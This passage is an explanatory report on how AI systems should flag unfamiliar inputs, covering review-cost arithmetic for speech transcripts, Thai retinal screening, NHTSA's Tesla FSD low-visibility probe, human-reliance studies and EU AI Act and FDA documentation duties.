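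A transcript with a 10% chance of error would cost 5 units on average without a review, so a review saves 3. At a 1% chance of error, the average cost is only 0.5 units, so a review would waste 1.5.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer's version is wrong with probability $r$, a review costs $2 + 50r$ on average, and the threshold rises to $4\% + r$. For a patient whose speech the staff mishear 30% of the time, a review is worthwhile only when the recogniser's chance of error exceeds 34%. Asking the patient to confirm a few important words may then be better than a review.

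The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the operator has only an estimate. In the transcript "what Apple trained at", an operator who read the confidence scores as probabilities would estimate a 4% chance of error for the wrong word, "trained", and 7% and 6% for the correct words on either side. The rule would send the two correct words to staff and accept the wrong one.

The cost can be large even if the estimates are right for most inputs. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 recordings and its recogniser estimates a 2% chance of error for each. The estimate is correct for the 900 familiar recordings, but the true chance for the 100 unfamiliar ones is 30%. Under the rule, the clinic reviews no recordings and pays for 48 errors. The table compares this policy with three others. The imperfect detector accepts 95% of familiar recordings and flags 60% of unfamiliar ones.

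| Policy | Reviews | Errors that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimates and review nothing | 0 | 48 | 2,400 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Review what an imperfect detector flags | 105 | 29.1 | 1,665 |
| Review exactly the unfamiliar recordings | 100 | 18 | 1,100 |

The imperfect detector flags 45 familiar and 60 unfamiliar recordings. About 18% of the flagged transcripts contain an error, compared with about 3% of the others, so the 4% rule gives the right decision for both groups. To get this benefit, the clinic needs only the error rates of flagged and unflagged transcripts, not a reliable probability for each recording. It can measure those rates by having staff transcribe a random sample from each group.

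### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and patients may go blind if doctors find the damage too late. In Thailand, nurses screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system to read these photographs. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

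Under the older procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist. Nurses varied in how well they could read the images. The new system gave a result while the patient was still there, but only if the photograph was good enough. According to Beede and colleagues, it rejected 21% of the photographs. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and the system could reject a photograph for a slight blur or a dark patch.

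Refusing a poor photograph is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar input, because a system that guessed could miss disease. But the clinics' procedure required a referral after each refusal, so patients had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, often losing a day's work, without knowing whether anything was wrong with their eyes. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system refused images they could read themselves.

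The share of patients with a refused photograph could exceed the share of photographs refused. If each patient has one photograph per eye and refusals are independent, a refusal rate of 21% means 38% of patients have at least one refused photograph. If poor lighting spoils both photographs together, the figure is closer to 21%. A developer who tests single photographs will not notice the difference.

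The partners later changed the study's procedure. Google reports that specialists began reviewing the refused photographs together with the patient's medical records, so a refusal no longer led automatically to a referral. The detector could keep the same standard for image quality, but specialists now had to spend time on reviews that could spare patients a trip.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This figure combines all four reasons, so it is only an upper limit on the share referred for ungradable images. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, but that doesn't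 measure the burden of ungradable images either. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment on the trial, lists more objective decisions about ungradable images as one of the advantages about which the trial left questions open.

Beede told NZ Optics, in *Adding a human perspective to AI*, that developers should evaluate such systems in clinics before deploying them widely. For a refusal rule, this means testing with the clinic's own cameras, rooms and staff, and counting how many patients are sent elsewhere because of refusals.

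### Late warnings in Tesla cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, responds when its cameras' view is impaired. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect glare, fog or dust and warn the driver.

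NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it closed the preliminary evaluation on March 18, 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), records one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also included other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

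A warning is of little use if it comes too late for the operator to act. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 45 metres before braking and another 64 metres before it stops. The driver therefore needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and earlier if glare or fog hides the obstacle from the driver too.

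Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

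In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes just before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The upgrade isn't a finding that the system is defective. NHTSA's opening summary (2026) adds six recent incidents that may be related.

In a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asks how long its driving system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system disengaging. A test could measure each of these times separately. A fast detector can still produce a late warning if the software waits too long to display it. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and whether drivers can dismiss the alerts.

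In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of whether drivers still noticed that they had to intervene. A driver who is not looking at the screen may miss a yellow message with no chime. According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

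Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after October 13, still describes the engineering analysis as ongoing. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

### How people respond to unfamiliar cases

A warning helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people notice unfamiliar cases without a warning. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described.

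The researchers trained simple models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases. For each task, 1,296 participants recruited online each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some saw the model's prediction and an explanation, and others worked without this help. The table shows how accurate people and models were on their own.

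| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, participants did worse than the model alone, whatever help they received. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group did significantly better than the model. Human review may therefore not correct the model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. However, the participants were not judges, and a clinic's staff would have more relevant experience.

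The interface did not tell participants which cases were unfamiliar. Even so, in the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task about release before trial, they also agreed less with its wrong predictions. But agreement in that task also fell among people who had never seen a prediction, so at least part of the drop must come from how people judged younger defendants. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that participants sensed when to distrust the model. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on unfamiliar cases, although the model was less accurate on them.

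Explanations didn't solve the problem. Some participants could change details, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, they found the help more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but they were no more accurate and agreed with wrong predictions just as often. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing users how similar a case is to the training data. They also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin from the same year, in which people knew about the shift.

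*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, proposes that when people correct an AI system's numerical predictions, their corrections are too similar in size on ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose the system's forecasts are 2 units too low on ordinary cases and 20 too low on unusual ones. Someone who adds 8 to every forecast will overshoot by 6 on the ordinary cases and still be 12 short on the unusual ones. A warning that distinguishes the two kinds of case could improve both corrections, because people would also know when a forecast needs little change.

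People can also trust a system too little. In the experiment in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people debugged an AI system to help them judge when to rely on it. Participants averaged 64% accuracy, although the system's accuracy was 80%. They underestimated the system and believed they could do better. The experiment wasn't about unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests a risk that a reader who sees many warnings may start to overrule correct answers that carry no flag.

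Some operators may prefer to combine the two judgements, for example by averaging a doctor's estimate with the model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate. Weights that work on familiar cases may therefore fail on flagged ones. The paper measures this relationship by dividing the covariance of the human and AI forecasts by the variance of the AI forecasts. The result is roughly how far the human forecast rises when the AI forecast rises by one unit. Operators can compute this ratio without knowing the correct answers, but a change in it doesn't show whether the person or the model has become less accurate.

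A clinic can test its own warning with recordings that already have correct transcripts. Half the staff would check the AI's transcripts with the warning, and the other half would check the same transcripts without it. The clinic would then compare how many errors each group corrected, how many correct words it changed, and how long it took. Counting only corrected errors would favour a warning that made staff doubt everything.

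### Frequent false alarms

The cost rule can justify reviews that rarely find an error. At a 4% chance of error, 24 reviews in 25 will confirm that the transcript was right. Even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare, as in the earlier base-rate example. People who repeatedly find nothing wrong tend to look less carefully, and some will dismiss the warning without reading it.

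If staff miss half the errors in the transcripts they review, each review prevents half as much harm, and the threshold for review doubles from 4% to 8%. With the imperfect detector above, 18% of flagged transcripts contain an error. Reviewing them is worthwhile only if staff catch more than about 22% of those errors, since $0.18 \times 0.22 \times 50 \approx 2$. Below that, the reviews cost the clinic more than they save, and the clinic may wrongly believe that somebody has checked the transcripts.

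A detector that flags less will also miss more. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests details of every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, including any effect the update had on missed detections. Braking for harmless glare can annoy or endanger a car's occupants, but a change that stops it may also suppress a warning the driver needs.

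An operator can reduce the burden of warnings without changing the detector. The operator can interrupt staff only for possible errors that would matter, such as a changed dose, and mark less important words in the text without interrupting anyone. The operator can also group several doubtful words from one recording into a single warning. To check whether staff still pay attention, the clinic can occasionally insert a flagged transcript with a known error and count how often they correct it, as long as no such transcript reaches a patient's record.

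### What a useful warning contains

A warning should state what is unusual, which output it affects, what the reader should do, and how often such warnings are right. A transcription service could easily display this instead:

> **Warning:** Low confidence. This transcript may contain errors.

Every transcript may contain errors, so the reader learns almost nothing. The message doesn't identify a word to check or suggest how to check it. A better version would appear next to the doubtful words, before the reader can save the transcript:

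> **Check "fifteen milligrams" before saving.** The recording is unclear at 0:42, and a second recogniser returned "fifty milligrams". Play 0:39–0:46, and ask the patient if you are still unsure. In our last check, 18 of 100 transcripts with this warning contained an error, compared with 3 of 100 without it.

The figures come from the invented example above. Readers learn from them that most flagged transcripts are correct, that an error in one is still about six times as likely as usual, and that a transcript without a warning can be wrong. The clinic has to update the figures when it changes the recogniser or the threshold, because an outdated figure would mislead readers more than no figure.

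The warning describes only what the system has measured. Comparing a recording's features with those of past recordings doesn't show whether noise, an accent or a medical condition caused the difference, so "the recording is unclear" is safer than guessing the reason. If the system has identified the cause, such as a disconnected microphone, the warning should name it because the remedy depends on it.

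Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling people how an AI system performs on particular subgroups of cases. The last sentence of the better warning does this for flagged and unflagged transcripts. More specific groups, such as telephone recordings or drug names, could help the reader more if the clinic has enough labelled examples of each.

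A driver at motorway speed has no time to read a detailed warning, so the alert can do little more than tell the driver to take control, in a form that a distracted person will notice. The written instructions, which the driver can read beforehand, should explain when the cameras fail and how reliable the alert is.

### Warnings that reveal a disability

A flag on unusual speech may reveal that the speaker has a disability. If a bank's telephone system shows staff the label "atypical speaker", they may infer an illness that the caller had not mentioned, or assume that the caller is drunk or confused. The label could also remain in the customer's file for years. It would often be wrong, because most of a dysarthria detector's flags are false alarms when few callers have the condition.

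The usual reply is to flag the transcript, not the caller. A warning such as "Check this amount against the recording" gives the bank's staff what they need without making a claim about the caller's health. The same warning works for a caller with dysarthria and for one standing next to a busy road.

This is a good rule for wording, but it doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the service flags 5% of transcripts from typical speakers and 60% from people with severe dysarthria. After ten calls, the chance of at least five flags is 83% for a person with severe dysarthria and less than one in ten thousand for a typical speaker. Anyone who can count flags by customer can therefore identify many of the people affected, even if no single flag mentions speech. The operator should delete a flag once staff have dealt with it, limit access to the logs, and avoid keeping totals for each customer.

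If an operator deletes everything, it won't know which callers have speech disorders and can't measure whether the system serves them worse. It can instead ask volunteers with these disorders to take part in regular tests, and keep their recordings and results separate from customer accounts. The clinic's staff already know their patients' diagnoses, but a company that processes the transcripts may not, so the clinic can do the same with patients who agree.

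Some patients may prefer to register a speech disorder once and get more time to speak, a personal recogniser or a direct line to staff, instead of repeating the same sentence on every call. The service should offer these options to everyone without asking for a diagnosis.

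## What operators are told before use: documentation and legal duties

The clinic's staff can see a warning during use only after a patient has spoken. Before that, when the clinic chooses a speech recogniser and decides which patients will use it, they depend mostly on the provider's documentation. The documentation is useful only if it states the range of inputs for which the provider has evidence that the system works, and describes that range in terms the clinic can compare with its own patients.

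### A declared range that operators can check

Engineers who work on automated driving and aviation call this range the operational design domain. For a car, it covers conditions such as road type, speed, weather and light. A limit is useful only if somebody can tell when conditions have passed it. For example, a sensor can check a limit such as "not for use when visibility is below 150 metres", but a driver told "not for use in poor visibility" has to guess what counts as poor.

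A provider can turn a declared range into such checks in four steps:

1. List the factors that change the error rate.
2. Test the system at several levels of each factor, and set the limit where errors become too frequent for the intended use.
3. Name a measurement for each limit and the person or program that makes it.
4. State what should happen beyond the limit, for example that a person transcribes the recording.

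The table applies this to a speech recogniser, with invented limits.

| Factor | Vague statement | Limit that someone can check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Use in a quiet place | Speech at least 15 decibels louder than the background | The software, on each recording |
| Length | Best with short recordings | 2 to 60 seconds | The software |
| Task | For professional use | Dictation that a person reads before signing | The clinic |
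| Speech disorder | Accuracy may vary | At most 20% of words wrong on ten set sentences | The clinic, once per patient and again if the speech changes |

Severity of dysarthria is harder to measure than noise, so the last row uses a short reading test. The test is imprecise. If a patient reads 80 words and the recogniser gets 16 wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 13% to 30%, even if errors are independent. A clinic should therefore treat a patient near the limit as outside the range, or ask them to read more sentences.

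When a provider states a separate limit for each factor, the limits can allow unusual combinations that the training data doesn't cover. Suppose the provider of a runway detector declares that the detector works up to 3 kilometres from the runway and from 10 to 200 metres above it. An aircraft on a normal three-degree descent is about 157 metres up at 3 kilometres. One that is only 20 metres up at that distance is within both limits, but the training images may include nothing like its view. The provider should therefore state which combinations it has tested. For a speech recogniser, five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations. No provider will test them all with real speakers, so it has to choose the ones its customers will meet most often.

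### Training data and test results

A provider can truthfully describe a speech recogniser as "trained on diverse speech" even if it gets half of a severely dysarthric speaker's words wrong. The phrase does not specify which conditions the recordings include or how many people made them. If a million-hour training set included a hundred hours of dysarthric speech, that speech would make up only 0.01% of the total.

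The clinic could not work out the error rate even from a full list of the training data. Tobin and colleagues trained one recogniser on the same recordings as another but with a different weight, and it made about twice as many errors on mildly affected speakers. The description "trained on 1,158 hours of disordered speech" fits both recognisers.

What the clinic needs is a test result for each condition and severity, with the number of people tested. It also needs the version of the model, because providers can replace a commercial service behind an unchanged product name. An invented entry for a dictation product might contain the following:

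| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, tested in March 2026 |
| Intended use | English dictation that a person checks. Not for controlling equipment or assessing speech |
| Recordings | One adult at a time, 2 to 60 seconds, speech at least 15 decibels louder than the background |
| Test method | New speakers and new sentences; transcripts of the intended words; error rate capped at 100% per recording |
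| Severity | Rated by two speech therapists on the scale in the test report |
| Outside the range | Severe dysarthria, aphasia, children, overlapping speakers |
| Known failures | Invented sentences during long pauses, often with high confidence |
| Changes | At most two new versions a year, each with a new results table; the old version stays available for six months |

The results table would follow:

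| Speakers | People tested | Word error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 200 | 4% | 3–5% |
| Stuttering | 45 | 12% | 9–15% |
| Mild dysarthria | 40 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Moderate dysarthria | 35 | 21% | 16–26% |
| Severe dysarthria | 30 | 48% | 39–57% |
| Aphasia | 6 | 24% | 10–41% |

The provider should keep the aphasia row even though six people are too few for a reliable figure, because a clinic that sees the wide interval will know to run its own test. Readers can also see from the rows for severe dysarthria and aphasia why the entry lists both groups as outside the range.

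With such a table the clinic can estimate its own error rate. If 60% of the dictated words come from typical speakers, 20% from people with mild dysarthria, and 10% each from people with moderate and severe dysarthria, the expected rate is

$$0.6 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 21\% + 0.1 \times 48\% = 10.7\%$$

That is well over twice the 4% that a brochure would probably quote, and the severely affected tenth accounts for nearly half of it.

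### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates this kind of documentation, but mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk. One group is systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). The other is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to the preamble to a recent amendment, AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment (Council of the EU, 2026).

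That amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the articles discussed below are therefore law, but providers and operators do not yet have to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems.

An ordinary dictation app probably belongs to neither group. The same recogniser could become part of a high-risk system if an employer used it to transcribe and score job interviews, where a candidate's stutter might lower the score. It could also become part of one if a manufacturer built it into a voice-controlled infusion pump. The amended Act excludes functions that serve only convenience but includes any function whose failure would endanger health. The pump's voice control would be included even if the maker called it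 a convenience, because mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" would endanger the patient's health.

A system for an Annex III use is also exempt if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm, though the provider must document that assessment and authorities can ask to see it. Systems on the market before the duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that providers and operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. So an employer could keep using a recogniser bought in 2027 for years without receiving the documents described below.

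A company that supplies a recogniser to the maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of openly licensed components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

### What the instructions must contain

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. The Commission's *Article 15* also requires the instructions to declare the accuracy measures used. A line such as "word error rate 48% for severe dysarthria" would satisfy both requirements for that group.

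The Act does not clearly require such a line, though. A provider has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and only for groups on which it intends the system to be used. A provider that never intended its interview software for people with dysarthria could argue that it does not have to report performance for them. The Act also requires specifications for the input data, where a declared range would go, only "when appropriate".

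The clause on foreseeable circumstances is harder to avoid. Published tests have shown for years that dysarthria raises error rates, so a provider can hardly call the problem unforeseeable. The provider might still try to comply with a single sentence that gives no error rate, such as "accuracy may be lower for atypical speech". But Article 13 also requires information to be complete, clear and relevant to operators, and a sentence that covers both a 7% and a 48% error rate is hardly complete. The Act sets no numerical standard that would settle the matter, and Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

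Providers may hesitate to collect the data for such a table because a diagnosis is sensitive health information. The Digital Omnibus added an Article 4a that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must strictly control access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Operators, and providers of other systems, may do the same under similar conditions, although the article doesn't oblige them to look for bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. This should be easy to show for atypical speech, since tests on synthetic speech greatly understated the errors of the Mandarin recogniser described earlier.

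### Whether the Act requires an alert for one unfamiliar input

None of the five articles discussed here (13, 14, 15, 26 and 72) mentions an alert for a single unfamiliar input. The closest requirement is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can meet it by building a measure into the system or by describing one for the operator to carry out, such as checking a sample of transcripts each week.

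Commentators have suggested alerts as one way to comply. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* gives dashboard warnings as an example for Article 14. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a system that alerts people when performance drops. The legal text of Article 15 does not require such alerts, and a risk monitor could satisfy this checklist item without flagging an individual caller whose speech the recogniser can't transcribe.

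Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and it names backup and fail-safe plans as options. It doesn't mention distribution shift. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), researchers often use "robustness", a word in the article's title, to mean a system's ability to handle such shift, such as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. If courts read the word the same way, a provider would have to prepare its system for foreseeable shifts, but it could do so with a better model or a backup instead of an alert.

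Some systems arguably need an alert anyway. If the reader of a fluent but wrong transcript can't listen to the recording and nobody checks a sample, the provider probably hasn't enabled anyone to detect unexpected performance. The argument is weaker for a draft letter that the speaker reads before it goes out. Article 14 does not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide either case. For now, the safest reading is that the Act requires disclosure of known limits and some workable means of oversight.

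### What operators must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duties. An operator must use the system according to its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. An operator that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose.

That last duty fits a bank's customer records better than live speech. An employer controls the microphone and the room in a job interview, but not how a candidate speaks. If the instructions place severe dysarthria outside the declared range, running an interview with a candidate who has it through the system would go against the instructions, and turning the candidate away could be unlawful discrimination. The employer needs another way to assess these candidates, such as having an interviewer listen to the recording, and should arrange it before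 the first one applies. A clear declared range therefore shifts some work from the provider to the operator, who would not know to do it if the range were vague.

Operators must also monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider of what they find. If they have reason to think that a system used as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. The provider's instructions thus limit what an operator is likely to look for. For example, if the instructions give only an average error rate, an operator can follow them without ever counting errors among people who stutter.

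Operators must also keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them, unless other law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. This affects the privacy advice in the previous section because an operator whose logs include flags on unusual speech may not be free to delete each flag once staff have dealt with it. The operator can still restrict who reads the logs and avoid counting flags per customer.

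The provider has to monitor the system too. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. This data may come from operators or other sources. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 72 itself, so the monitoring duty presumably has no practical effect until those rules apply.

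Article 72 doesn't specify error rates by group. The template could ask for them, and for random samples instead of complaints alone.

### Aircraft, cars and machinery

Articles 13 to 15 will not apply directly to AI in aircraft or cars. The Act leaves these products to their own safety laws, which, according to its preamble, will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account whenever it adopts new rules on AI safety components, but the content and timing of those rules remain open.

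So the amendment does not itself require an aircraft maker to check in flight that inputs stay within the operational design domain, or to warn the crew when they leave it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency prepares the technical rules for aviation, and its proposals do not bind manufacturers until they are formally adopted. For a landing system, a rule modelled on Article 13 would result in a written list of conditions, such as fog or glare. In writing a rule modelled on Article 14, regulators would have to take into account that a crew close to the ground has a few seconds at most to notice unexpected performance, so the case for an automatic check is much stronger than it is for dictation.

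The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery regulation, and those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the infusion pump as a medical device, but probably not the dictation app, because a medical device must have a medical purpose. Manufacturers must follow the FDA's approval rules but not its guidance, which contains recommendations.

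The main document on labelling and monitoring is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft with "Draft – Not for Implementation" on every page. It has appendices on transparency, performance validation and usability, and an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model much like the sample entry above. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the draft also recommends how and when companies should describe their plans for monitoring a device after sale.

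In spring 2026, the FDA still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive's report of a speech by Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre. Tarver also said that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them on such patients. This resembles the EU's reference to groups "on which the system is intended to be used" and has the same weakness, because the maker of a voice-controlled pump could describe its intended users as nurses without mentioning nurses who stutter. An undated list of the FDA's planned guidance puts the final version on its B-list, which is for lower-priority documents. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

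The FDA (2026) has only asked for opinions on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. Under one idea in the discussion paper, manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own, since a change in the foundation model can alter how theirs behaves. This would matter to anyone who buys a product that contains another company's model.

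| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for Annex III uses | Adopted; applies from December 2, 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| EU AI Act, duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Adopted; applies from August 2, 2028 | Yes, from that date |
| EU aviation law as amended in 2026 | In force since July 27, 2026 | On the Commission when it writes new rules |
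| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since August 2025 | No |
| FDA guidance on the whole life of AI devices | Draft of January 2025; final version still planned in spring 2026 | No |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices | Published in August 2026; comments closed October 19, 2026 | No |

### What to disclose again after adaptation

Adapting a model to one kind of input can make every figure in its documentation wrong, including figures for people the adaptation was not meant to affect. Qwen3-ASR, for example, became much worse at transcribing public talks after training on dysarthric speech. A provider that updated only the documented results for dysarthric speech would hide this decline. Adaptation can also change confidence scores, so any advice on thresholds needs to be tested again.

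The EU Act treats a change to a system differently depending on whether the provider planned it. The provider's instructions must list the changes it had determined by the initial conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning within those limits, the resulting change is not a substantial modification. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment.

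A planned change can still call for new instructions, because Article 13 requires correct information about the accuracy operators can expect. If the change affects the accuracy figures, the provider should revise them. The Act doesn't state how large the difference has to be, so a provider could promise in advance to publish new figures whenever any figure changes by more than two percentage points.

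Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A recogniser that adapts to its own transcripts and keeps the changes nearly fits this description, although its outputs alter the model rather than the recordings. The provider of a recogniser that resets after every recording can test the whole procedure once and publish the results as it would for a fixed model. If the recogniser keeps its changes, the published figures describe only its starting point, and the provider would have to say how far it may drift and what triggers a reset.

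Under Article 25, an operator legally becomes a system's provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that fine-tunes interview software on recordings of people who stutter could therefore take on a provider's testing and documentation duties, while an employer that tolerates the software's errors would keep the lighter duties of an operator. Providers can remove this disincentive by including fine-tuning or personal models in their planned changes, with a fixed procedure and a test for each new model.

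The original provider must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specifies that this help includes information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose recogniser can include this prohibition in its terms, and a customer who builds interview software on it anyway would have to find the failures without the company's help.

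In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes to a device with premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk products, generally require a further application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change consistent with the plan does not require one if the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and requirements to label them or notify users. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate changes beforehand and then implement them exactly as planned. The guidance it summarises includes six scenarios showing when a plan is enough and when the company needs a new submission.

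For the voice-controlled pump, a plan might allow retraining twice a year on new recordings of dysarthric speech. The pump's maker could release a new version only if the error rate on drug doses fell for dysarthric speakers and rose by no more than 0.1 percentage points for typical speakers. This rule would keep a model that failed like Qwen3-ASR out of hospitals. Such a plan would be less suited to a pump that adapted continuously to each nurse, because nobody could test every version before use.

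A clinic whose dictation app is covered by neither the Act nor the FDA's plan can ask for similar protections in its contract: notice before each new version, an updated results table with a row for each condition, and enough time on the old version to run its own recordings through the new one.
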